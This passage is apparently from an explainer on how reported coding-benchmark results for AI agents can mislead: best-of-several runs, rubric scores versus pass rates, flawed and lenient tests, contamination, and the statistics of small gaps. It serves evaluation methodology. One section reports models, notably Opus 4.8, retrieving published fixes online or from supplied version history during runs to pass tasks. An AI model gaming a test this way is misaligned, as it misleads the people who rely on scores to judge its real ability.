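Modern agents show gaps of a similar kind. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran each combination of model and harness four times on every task and published both the best result per task and the average. On benchmarks with a simple pass or fail, the best of four is pass@4. Some of their results on a set of 45 SWE-bench tasks are:

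| Model and harness | Best of 4 | Average of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI | 86.7% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 in OpenCode | 82.2% | 62.8% |
| MiniMax M3 in DeepAgents | 55.6% | 31.1% |
| Kimi K2.7 in Pi CLI | 51.1% | 42.2% |

GPT-5.5 beats MiniMax M3 in OpenCode on both measures. But if MiniMax had published its best-of-four score next to GPT-5.5's average, it would have appeared to lead by almost 17 points. The order of the last two rows also depends on the measure. MiniMax in DeepAgents beats Kimi by two tasks when counting tasks solved at least once, but its average is 11 points lower.

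Zhang and colleagues found that the best of four results was higher than the average in all 76 combinations of model, harness and benchmark they compared. The best result can't be lower than the average, so the size of the gap is more informative. It ranges from about 8 to 25 points on the 45 SWE-bench tasks, excluding the two systems tested only in their makers' own harnesses, and is typically about 28 points on VitaBench, where agents handle service requests over several turns.

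Zhang and colleagues also report a "valid completion rate", the share of attempts that end normally and submit something the grader can evaluate, whether or not it is correct. On ClawMark, a benchmark of multi-day workflows, Kimi K2.7 had a valid completion rate of 100% in Codex CLI but an average score of 12 out of 100. In DeepAgents, its valid completion rate was only 53% but its average score was 59, partly because an attempt can earn credit before it crashes.

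The reported percentage also depends on whether it includes attempts that passed but did not end normally. Under the official rules, which include them, MiniMax M3 scores 31.1% in DeepAgents and 30.6% in Codex CLI on the SWE-bench tasks. Without them, its score falls to 25.6% in DeepAgents and stays at 30.6% in Codex CLI, so the order reverses.

### FrontierCode's pass rate and rubric score

Lu and colleagues base FrontierCode's pass rate only on blockers, the criteria a maintainer would insist on before merging. Their rubric score also includes less important qualities, such as type safety and readability.

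Imagine a task where the blockers carry 70 points out of 100, readability 20 and type safety 10. A patch that meets the blockers but is hard to read passes with 80 points. A beautifully readable patch that misses one blocker gets nothing. Partial credit therefore goes only to attempts that have already passed. If five attempts earn 100, 80, 0, 0 and 0 points, the pass rate is 40% and the rubric score is 36%. In general,

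rubric score = pass rate × average mark of the passing attempts

The average mark can't exceed 100%, so the rubric score can't exceed the pass rate for the same runs.

Blockers can cover much more than whether the code works. One FrontierCode task asks for a C++ function called `LOG_WARNING()` that a project should use for all its warnings. Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long warning, then wrote the remaining lines straight to the standard error stream. Users would see the same text as if every line had gone through the function. But if a developer later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, part of the warning would go to the wrong place. One of the blockers requires the whole message to go through the function, so these attempts score zero on FrontierCode, though they would pass a test that checked only the output.

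The difference between score and pass rate is big enough to distort a comparison. On 30 June 2026, Cognition (2026) wrote on X that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 "scores 53.8% and has a 57.6% pass rate" on FrontierCode Extended. Cognition's *Claude Sonnet 5 is now available in Devin* (2026), published the same day, charts Extended results under the label "Score". Sonnet 5's passing attempts earned an average of about 93% of the available marks (53.8 divided by 57.6), or slightly more if the two figures come from different reasoning efforts.

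Opus 4.8 had scored 51.8% on Extended earlier that month, 2.0 points below Sonnet 5's score. Comparing Sonnet 5's pass rate with Opus 4.8's score would give Sonnet 5 a lead of 5.8 points, almost three times as large.

### The label on the SWE-1.7 table

Pan and colleagues captioned the whole SWE-1.7 results table "Pass rate (%)". The caption suits the Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Multilingual results, but the FrontierCode column probably contains rubric scores.

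Epoch AI, which takes its FrontierCode 1.1 Main data from Cognition's leaderboard, describes the figures as rubric scores and notes that Cognition reports a pass rate separately. LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, found that the leaderboard's data file lists GPT-6 Astra's 53.3% as a composite score averaged over five runs. Cognition printed the same figure in its SWE-2 launch table in September, next to 42.0% for SWE-1.7.

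If the September figure for SWE-1.7 is a score and the July figure of 42.3% is a pass rate from the same runs, the model's passing attempts must have earned over 99% of the available marks. Sonnet 5's passing attempts earned about 93%, though on a different set of tasks. It seems more likely that both figures for SWE-1.7 are scores and that Cognition revised the result slightly.

The digits are stronger evidence. Five runs on each of Main's 100 tasks make 500 attempts, so a pass rate has to be a multiple of 0.2 percentage points. A pass rate of 42.3%, for example, would require 211.5 passes. Five of the eight figures in the column, those for SWE-1.7, Kimi K2.7 Code, Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.2, are not multiples of 0.2. A rubric score can take any value because it averages fractional marks. The same check correctly distinguishes Sonnet 5's pass rate from its rubric score on Extended, where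 five runs make 750 attempts. The pass rate of 57.6% is exactly 432 passes, but no whole number of passes rounds to the rubric score of 53.8%.

The caption is probably wrong for this column, but that conclusion assumes that Cognition followed its published procedure. A pass rate could also end in an odd digit if Cognition ran some models more than five times or excluded runs that failed for technical reasons.

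If the figures are rubric scores, the share of tasks SWE-1.7 solved would be higher than 42.3%, at about 45% if its passing attempts earned marks similar to Sonnet 5's. The caption would then slightly understate SWE-1.7's pass rate, so it seems unlikely to be an attempt to flatter the model.

As long as the whole column uses one metric, the ranking by that metric is unaffected, but two models this close could rank differently on the other metric. For example, if passing attempts earned an average of 93% of the marks for SWE-1.7 and 96% for GPT-5.5, scores of 42.3% and 43.0% would correspond to pass rates of 45.5% and 44.8%. SWE-1.7 would then lead by 0.7 points instead of trailing by 0.7.

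### The best of several reasoning efforts

Cognition also tests each model on FrontierCode at every available reasoning effort and reports the highest five-run average. Choosing the highest average brings back some of the luck that averaging removes, just as choosing the best of several subsets does.

Suppose a model's true score is 50% at each of five reasoning efforts, and luck typically moves each measured average by 2 points. The highest of the five scores will average about 52.3%. With two efforts, the highest will average about 51.1%, and with only one there is no upward bias. An equally capable model tested at one effort would therefore appear about 2.3 points worse on average than the model tested at five, more than three times the gap between SWE-1.7 and GPT-5.5.

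The bias is much smaller if one effort setting is clearly the best. If the true score were 50% at "max" and 40% at every other setting, "max" would almost always score highest, so luck would hardly affect the choice. Having a "max" setting would still raise the model's reported score, but that gain is real and available to its users.

Reporting each model's score at its best effort setting is fair if every model has the same number of settings. All the scores may then be a little too high, but the differences between them should be roughly right, provided that luck affects the models about equally. Fixing the setting in advance is also fair. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark of very long tasks in which every model runs at its maximum effort. The headline score is the average of five runs, and the best and worst runs appear separately. Publishing the score at every setting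 also avoids the problem. According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard for CursorBench, the internal benchmark of the coding tool Cursor, lists most models once per effort level. A company that wants to advertise only its best setting could choose it using one batch of runs and report the score from a fresh batch.

Cognition applies the same rule to every model and published it a month before SWE-1.7 came out. There is also a good argument for the rule, because users can choose the effort themselves and "high" may mean different things for two companies' models. However, "every available reasoning effort" gives more chances to a model with more settings. In July, that could have helped or hurt SWE-1.7, depending on how many settings it and its rivals had.

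Choosing the best-scoring reasoning effort also affects claims about price, since a model usually costs more to run at higher efforts. The claim "Frontier Intelligence at a Fraction of the Cost" needs a score and a cost from the same setting. Cognition's charts for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models show the score and average cost per run as a separate dot for each reasoning effort.

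## Faulty tests and leaked solutions in selected task sets

A benchmark score depends on the tests to separate correct patches from wrong ones, however a company averages its runs. A test that is too strict can reject a correct patch and lower the score, while one that is too lenient can accept a wrong patch and raise it. A pass also doesn't show that the model solved the task if it remembered the original fix or found it online.

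### One strict test and one lenient test

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) illustrates strict tests with a task from Pylint, a Python code checker that includes a tool for drawing diagrams of a program's classes. A user opened an issue asking for the tool to read type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who added this feature put part of the code in a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the issue never mentions. If a model writes a working solution without a function of that name, the tests will crash before checking any diagrams.

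SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, provides an example of lenient tests. It gives the model a list of requirements along with the problem description. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes an analysis by Claude of a task from the email service Tutanota. The tests check the core functionality but not some of the other details in the requirements, so a patch that ignores those details can still pass.

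Suppose a model really solves a share s of its tasks, the tests reject a share a of correct patches, and they accept a share b of wrong ones. Then

pass rate = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

If the tests reject 10% of correct patches and accept 10% of wrong ones, a model that solves 80% of the tasks scores 74%, and one that solves 30% scores 34%. The measured gap is therefore 40 points instead of 50. Strict tests lower a strong model's score more because it writes more correct patches, and lenient tests raise a weak model's score more because it writes more wrong ones. The two error rates can also differ between models, for instance if one model has memorised the names that a strict test expects.

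### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The 93 developers who screened 1,699 tasks for SWE-bench Verified in 2024 looked mainly for errors that lower scores. They could report tests that were too easy to satisfy only in a free-form comment. In 38.3% of the tasks, at least one developer found the issue too vague, and in 61.1% at least one found the tests too strict. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and kept 500 of the about 539 that remained.

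Some flawed tasks remained in the benchmark. In June 2025, Brand and Denain inspected 40 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 of them invalid. From this, they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid.

OpenAI's audit of February 2026 examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, as in the Pylint example. In 18.8%, they checked for something the issue didn't specify. One SymPy task, for example, describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

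OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it had picked from o3's failures, which is 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The other 362 probably include few impossible tasks, since o3 solved them consistently. They could still have lenient tests, which an audit of a model's failures would mostly miss. The 16% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many tasks are unfairly hard, but not of how many are too easy to pass.

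If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could legitimately score more than 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, but by September 2026 a model had reached 97% in Vals AI's tests. That model failed only 15 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82. Either it used details that the issues don't mention, or many of these tasks are less broken than the reviewers thought.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. Besides the faulty tests, it gave contamination as a reason.

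### Evidence for and against contamination

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2.

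To find out how widespread this was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the original fix and the tests, and up to 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of the task. A judge model rated how much new information each answer contained. Where the evidence of contamination looked strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI's researchers then reviewed the strong examples they published.

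All three models reproduced original fixes. Given part of one issue's title, GPT-5.2 returned the exact change, including a password check that the title doesn't mention. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed in another fix and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem and its fix when given only the task's ID.

These examples are strong evidence that the models had seen some of the solutions, but OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks each model could reproduce. A model that remembers a fix might also have been able to solve the task without it. The fix in Gemini's example changes the endings of two short text patterns, which a good coding model could work out.

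Leaderboard data gives some reason to doubt that contamination has a large effect. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026), a study mainly about whether leaderboard ranks are meaningful, tested whether the top ten systems did better on older tasks, whose fixes have had more time to spread across the web and into training data. The correlation between a task's year and the top systems' success was −0.069, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.148 to +0.012. The negative value means slightly more success on older tasks, but the interval includes zero. Even a correlation of −0.148 would account for only about 2% of the variation between tasks.

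The correlation would not reveal contamination that helped equally on old and new tasks. This is possible because SWE-bench dates from 2023 and the top systems from 2025, so even the newest solutions could have been in their training data. Liu and colleagues call age "only a proxy" and cite an experiment in which models had to name the faulty file from the issue text alone. The models were right 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects they had not seen. Some of that difference may come from knowing how Django is organised rather than from having memorised its bug fixes.

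The 51 tasks that the top ten systems all fail also seem to be harder than average, not merely broken. Developers estimated that 33% of them would take over an hour to fix, compared with 9% of the whole benchmark. But they expected about two thirds to take less than an hour, so faulty tests could explain many of the failures.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its probe found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a new audit had found that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

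An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one several times, with access to its code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process labelled 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their labels marked 249 (34.1% of the benchmark) as broken. The other 445 tasks did not get this closer review, so some of them may be broken too.

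In one task from the OpenLibrary project, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. Some of the other broken tasks have lenient tests, which make passing easier. If a third of the tasks were instead like the OpenLibrary one, a score of 80.3% would be impossible without some knowledge of the answers. The agents labeled 4.1% of the benchmark as having lenient tests, and the engineers labeled 9.4%.

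A score of 80.3% means the model passed 587 tasks. The table shows the minimum number of these that were broken in some way other than having lenient tests. This minimum assumes that the model passed every sound task and every task with lenient tests.

| | Agents' labels | Engineers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Broken because of lenient tests | 30 | 69 |
| Broken in other ways | 170 | 180 |
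| Highest score without passing any of the tasks broken in other ways | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Passes on those tasks needed to reach 80.3% | 26 | 36 |

These are minimums. If the model passed all the lenient tasks but only 90% of the sound ones, it must have passed 79 of the 170 or 84 of the 180, which is nearly half in either case.

The model may have learned the solutions in training. If its training data included OpenLibrary's code, for example, it could have learned to use two spaces. It may also have guessed correctly, since models can pick up a project's conventions from the surrounding code. OpenAI accepts that some models might create `get_annotation` without being prompted.

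A third possibility is that the labels are too severe. A strict test can reject many correct patches and still accept the one that most programmers would write, so a model could pass it fairly. The engineers labelled 49 more tasks as broken than the agents did, which suggests that deciding whether a task is broken is partly a matter of judgement. Lucky guesses and severe labels could plausibly explain 26 or 36 passes, but they are less convincing as the whole explanation for 80. The audit doesn't show how much each contributed.

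### Answers found during a run

Even if solutions are kept out of the training data, an agent may be able to look them up while it works. Most of these benchmarks use bugs that developers have already fixed, and the fixes remain on GitHub. The US standards agency NIST gave agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that they could install the software they needed, but this also let them look up newer versions of the code.

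Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a Cursor study in which an AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, at "max" effort, on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor, which was not told which runs had passed, concluded that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs. Usually the model found the merged pull request or the corrected file online, but sometimes it found the fix in the version history supplied with the benchmark's code.

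Cursor then repeated the tests after removing the version history and blocking internet access, except for downloads from approved software registries. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than one percentage point.

Opus 4.8 originally scored 87.1, with about 55 of those points coming from tasks where it retrieved the fix. Its score fell by only 14 points when Cursor cut off access, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. Assuming that the model couldn't solve any task where it looked up the fix would therefore greatly understate its ability.

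Looking up fixes can also change which model ranks first. On SWE-Bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored 79.2% with normal access, ahead of GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" effort with 77.8%. Under the stricter rules, Composer 2.5 fell behind, 71.6% to 74.4%. Cognition's launch table shows SWE-1.7 one point ahead of GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark. A lead that small means little unless readers know whether the models could look up the fixes.

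FrontierCode is exposed to the same problem because its tasks, though private, are based on public projects. Its emphasis on hard tasks may add to the risk. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model tested tried to recover the answer even when none was available, mostly on the hardest problems. According to Epoch AI, FrontierCode 1.1 gives a zero to runs that looked up a solution but does not penalize legitimate internet use.

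This rule is more realistic than cutting off the internet, which programmers use all the time, but it makes a FrontierCode score depend partly on how often a model looks up a fix. If Cursor had given zero to every run in which Opus 4.8 retrieved a fix, the model would have scored about 32% on SWE-Bench Pro, not the 73% it achieved without access. A FrontierCode score also depends on how reliably Cognition detects lookups, because a run with an undetected lookup can still earn full credit.

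### Patches that pass but would not be merged

Even when a model writes a patch without help and the patch passes sound tests, the project's maintainers might reject it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this happens. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

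The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They could accept it or ask for changes, as in an ordinary review. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. To allow for that strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%.

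After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower under the maintainers' review than under the automated tests (standard error 2.7 points). The unadjusted gap was 34.9 points. Even allowing for their strictness with human work, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half the patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests were too lenient. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. SWE-bench isn't presented as a test of code quality or project standards, but anyone who reads a pass as finished work will be misled. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models, so two models with similar test scores may leave a maintainer with different amounts of work.

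METR also checked whether tests were rejecting valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task (3.7%). OpenAI found flaws in most of the 138 tasks it audited, but it had selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, whereas METR's failed patches may simply have been wrong. With only 27 tasks, the true rate behind METR's 3.7% could also plausibly be as high as 19%.

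The study probably understates what the models could achieve with feedback, because they had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise a patch after review. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks, although METR told them that the patches had passed tests and asked them to overlook missing tests. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may be larger or smaller for current models.

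Lu and colleagues cite METR's work as a reason for creating FrontierCode, whose blockers cover much of what the maintainers objected to. To address the Pylint problem, FrontierCode also lets a language model adapt the tests for complex tasks to the function names and wording in a patch, so that a good solution doesn't fail over a name. However, the model could adapt the tests too loosely and let a wrong patch pass.

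Cognition reports 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, though its announcement applies the figure to false passes in one place and to all misclassifications in another. If SWE-Bench Pro misgraded 20% of attempts, for example, an 81% reduction would leave 3.8%. Errors at that rate would hardly change the comparison between SWE-1.7 and GPT-5.5 if they affected both models equally, but a small imbalance could account for the 0.7-point gap.

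## Whether a small gap between two models means anything

On FrontierCode Main, SWE-1.7 scored 42.3%, GPT-5.5 43.0% and Opus 4.8 46.5%. Chance affects all three figures, even if the grading is flawless, because results vary between runs and Cognition's maintainers might have written a different hundred tasks. The standard error is roughly how far a measured score typically falls from the score that unlimited runs and tasks would give.

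### The standard error of a pass rate

Take one model that attempts each of n tasks once. Each result is 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. If the model passes a share p of tasks of this kind in the long run, the variance of one result (its average squared distance from p) is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of that:

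SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error for SWE-1.7 is √(0.423 × 0.577 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points, and for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 it is about 5.0 points. A measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time, so a score of 42.3% from a single run per task would be compatible with a true score between 33% and 52%.

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For SWE-1.7 and either rival, that is 7.0 points. The gap to GPT-5.5 is 0.1 standard errors, and the gap to Opus 4.8 is 0.6. SWE-1.7's 12.2-point lead over Kimi K2.7 Code, the model it was built from, is only 1.8 standard errors. This calculation overstates the uncertainty, because Cognition ran each task five times and gave every model the same tasks, but it is the best estimate available from two percentages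 and a task count.

The formula treats the tasks as a random sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines them as drawn from an endless supply of similar questions, so that the score measures a skill beyond the questions tested. Cognition chose FrontierCode Main's tasks for their difficulty, not at random. The standard error therefore describes how much the result would vary if Cognition repeated its whole process of writing and selecting tasks. It doesn't measure how far the tasks differ from a buyer's own work. Someone who cares only about these 100 tasks can ignore task sampling, because the gap on them is a fixed quantity and only random variation between runs makes it uncertain, as Kotawala (2026) points out in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. Task sampling still matters for a claim of "frontier intelligence", which covers more than these 100 tasks.

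The tasks also have to be independent, and tasks from the same project often aren't. A model that knows a library well may pass all the tasks that use it. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error. FrontierCode's 150 tasks come from 36 projects, about four each, so the increase should be smaller, but the standard error would probably still rise.

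The formula is also unreliable for small benchmarks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that it usually gives error bars that are far too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. The problem is easiest to see near 0% or 100%. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the 50 Diamond tasks, and the formula puts its true score between −0.4% and 13.0%. For a score of 42% on 100 tasks, the standard formula and better ones give nearly the same range.

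### Why more runs cannot replace more tasks

If all 500 attempts from Cognition's five runs count as n, the formula gives SWE-1.7 a standard error of 2.2 points, less than half the earlier figure. This is correct only if all the variation is between runs, as it would be for a model with the same 42.3% chance of passing each task. If a model instead passed the same 42 tasks and failed the other 58 in every run, the four extra runs would add no information and its standard error would stay at 4.9 points.

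Real models lie between these extremes. Miller splits the variance into a part between tasks, because some are harder than others, and a part between runs at the same task. With K runs per task,

SE² = (variance between tasks + variance between runs / K) / n

More runs shrink only the second part, while more tasks shrink both. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of passing is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the tasks, which makes the variance 1/12 between tasks and 1/6 between runs. The standard errors are then:

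| Tasks | Runs per task | Attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.4 points |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.9 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 points |

Running 500 tasks once each gives a much more precise score than running 100 tasks five times each, although both take 500 attempts. Even unlimited runs of the 100 tasks would not make the score as precise.

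In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents on SWE-bench Verified ten times each. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. One agent averaged 34.4%, with single runs from 31.6% to 37.0%. Results still varied at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model picks its next word least randomly. In two such runs on the same Django task, the first 93 tokens (pieces of text) were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

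Variation between runs accounts for about half the total variance for the agent that averaged 34.4%, and about a quarter for a stronger one that averaged 63.5%. If the share for SWE-1.7 on FrontierCode is between those two, a rough guess is that its five-run score on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 3.8 to 4.4 points, much closer to 4.9 than to 2.2. Even on the same 100 tasks, repeating the five runs for two such models would typically shift the gap between them by about 2 points, three times the gap between SWE-1.7 and GPT-5.5.

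Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on Verified takes about nine runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. These estimates account only for random variation between runs, so they apply to comparisons of agents on those 500 tasks and no others.

FrontierCode's figures are probably rubric scores, so p(1 − p) slightly overstates their variance. If every mark s lies between 0 and 1, s² is at most s, so the average of s² is at most the average mark μ. The variance is the average of s² minus μ², so it is at most μ − μ², or μ(1 − μ), and equals that only if every mark is 0 or 1. For example, if each of SWE-1.7's passing attempts earned 93% of the marks, its single-run standard error would be 4.6 points instead of 4.9.

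### Comparing models task by task

When two models are tested on the same tasks, an easy or hard selection of tasks affects both scores, so much of that effect cancels out in the gap between them. Adding the two standard errors as if the models had been tested on different tasks ignores this and, as *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns, can hide real differences. A paired comparison instead uses the two models' results on each task.

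Suppose models A and B attempt 100 tasks once each. Both pass 35 and both fail 50. A alone passes 8, and B alone passes 7, so A scores 43% and B 42%. The standard paired test for pass-or-fail results, the exact McNemar test, works as follows:

1. Discard the 85 tasks on which the models agree. They add equally to both scores, so they can't contribute to the gap.
2. Count the disagreements in each direction, here 8 and 7.
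3. Assume that the models are equally good. Each disagreement is then like the toss of a fair coin.
4. Calculate the probability that 15 tosses would split at least as unevenly as the real results, in either direction. This is the p-value.

A split of 8 to 7 is the most even that 15 tosses can produce, so the p-value is 1. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. With 15 disagreements, a split of 11 to 4 isn't significant (p = 0.12) but 12 to 3 is (p = 0.035), so A would need to lead by 9 points.

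A smaller gap can be significant when two models disagree on fewer tasks, but only down to a limit. If all the disagreements favour one model, five give a p-value of 0.0625 and six give 0.031. The smallest gap the exact test can detect is therefore 6/n, as *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) notes. On 100 tasks, that is 6 points, which is larger than the gap between SWE-1.7 and either GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8.

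The limit applies to one run per task. Averages over several runs contain more detail, and researchers can compare them using a paired standard error, which is based on the difference between the two models' average scores on each task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much this can help on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. If the scores of two typical models are treated as independent, they need to be about 11 points apart for the difference to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many answers reduces it to 2 to 4. The equivalent on 100 tasks would be about 3 to 5 points. Opus 4.8's lead of 4.2 points might therefore be significant. Cognition could check this with its task-by-task results, but the launch table gives only totals. A gap of 0.7 points would be too small in any case.

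The same approach can show how many tasks a benchmark would need to detect a given difference. This example assumes that difficulty is spread evenly, as in the table above, that the two models' chances of passing have a correlation of 0.5, and that each model gets five runs per task. The standard error of the difference on 100 tasks is then 3.9 points. By Miller's planning formula, the true difference would have to be about 11 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Detecting a true difference of 0.7 points would take about 24,000 tasks.

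For example, *Legal Research Bench* (2026) reports scores of 42.9% for Opus 4.8 and 40.0% for GPT-5.5, two of SWE-1.7's rivals, on 413 legal questions. Opus 4.8 passes 52 questions that GPT-5.5 fails, and GPT-5.5 passes 39 that Opus 4.8 fails. The gap of about 3 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.17), even though the benchmark has four times as many questions as FrontierCode Main has tasks. By the same test, the difference is significant for two of the 12 pairs of models that are next to each other in the ranking.

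### An audit of the SWE-bench leaderboards

Liu and colleagues applied the McNemar test to SWE-bench's public leaderboards, which include results for each task. They analysed 254 submissions, each combining a model with a harness: 134 on Verified, 84 on Lite, 24 on the full set of 2,294 tasks and 12 on Multimodal. They downloaded the data in July 2026, but the submissions date from 2023 to 2025.

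The two leaders on Verified each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. Both solved 378 tasks and both failed 86. Of the remaining 36, each solved 18 that the other failed. The top ten systems all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so any difference in their results comes from the other 164.

None of the 29 pairs of adjacent systems in the Verified top thirty differed significantly. The median pair had 61 tasks that only one of the two systems solved, and the median gap in score was one task. A pair with both of those values would split the 61 tasks 31 to 30, which gives a p-value of 1. A split of 38 to 23 is still not significant (p = 0.072), and 39 to 22 is the first that is (p = 0.040). One system would therefore have to lead by 17 tasks, or 3.4 percentage points, for the difference to be significant. First and thirtieth place are only 44 tasks apart.

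Liu and colleagues also found no significant differences between systems up to five places apart, so the result isn't limited to immediate neighbours, which are close by definition. More distant systems do differ. Of the 435 possible pairs in the top thirty, 194 differ significantly when tested one at a time. However, 435 tests at the 5% level would produce about 22 false alarms even if all the systems were equally good. After a correction for the number of tests, 41 pairs remain significant. The correction matters for company tables too, since the eight models in the SWE-1.7 table form 28 pairs.

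Liu and colleagues suggest publishing groups instead of ranks. If a new group starts whenever a system is significantly worse than the current group's leader, the top thirty fall into three groups, of 8, 12 and 10 systems. With the correction there are only two groups, so the grouping is a rough guide that depends on how the differences are tested.

On the full 2,294-task set, 14 of 23 pairs of neighbouring systems differed significantly. Differences are easier to detect there because the set has more tasks and because the systems' scores range much more widely, from 0.2% to 52.6%. The median gap between neighbours was 42 tasks.

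When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on Verified using only the 209 tasks that at least one of the top twenty solved and at least one failed, the range of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but there were still no significant differences between neighbours. The McNemar test already ignores tasks on which a pair agrees, so restricting a benchmark to its hardest or most divisive tasks can widen gaps in percentage points without adding any evidence.

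The audit says nothing directly about models released in 2026, though the best of them have even less room to differ on Verified.

### "No significant difference" and "equally good"

The lack of a significant difference between SWE-1.7 and GPT-5.5 doesn't show that they are equally good. On a benchmark of five tasks, the exact test can never find a significant difference, even if one model passes every task and the other fails them all. If "not significantly worse" were enough to call a model frontier-level, companies would have an incentive to use small, noisy benchmarks.

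A claim that two models are about equally good needs evidence that the difference between them is small, which equivalence testing can provide. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then runs two tests. One has to rule out that the new model is worse by more than the margin, and the other that it is better by more than that. If each test uses the 5% level, both succeed only when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference (the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors) lies inside the margin. A company that only wants to show its model isn't much worse needs just the first test.

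If "within a few points" means within 5, the interval for the difference can't extend below −5. SWE-1.7 trails GPT-5.5 by 0.7 points, which leaves 4.3 points and requires a standard error of the difference below 2.6. With the 3.9 points estimated above, the interval runs from −7.1 to +5.7, so the results don't support the claim. They might support it if the two models' results on individual tasks are much more alike than that estimate assumes. SWE-1.7 trails Opus 4.8 by 4.2 points, which leaves only 0.8 and requires a standard error below 0.5. A hundred tasks can't realistically provide that. SWE-1.7 did score within 5 points of Opus 4.8, but the table doesn't establish that their underlying pass rates are that close.

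Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of tasks that an equivalence test needs. It depends on the margin m and on the share d of tasks where the models disagree:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

The 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of success if the models really are equal. For the median disagreement in the SWE-bench audit, 61 tasks in 500, the formula gives:

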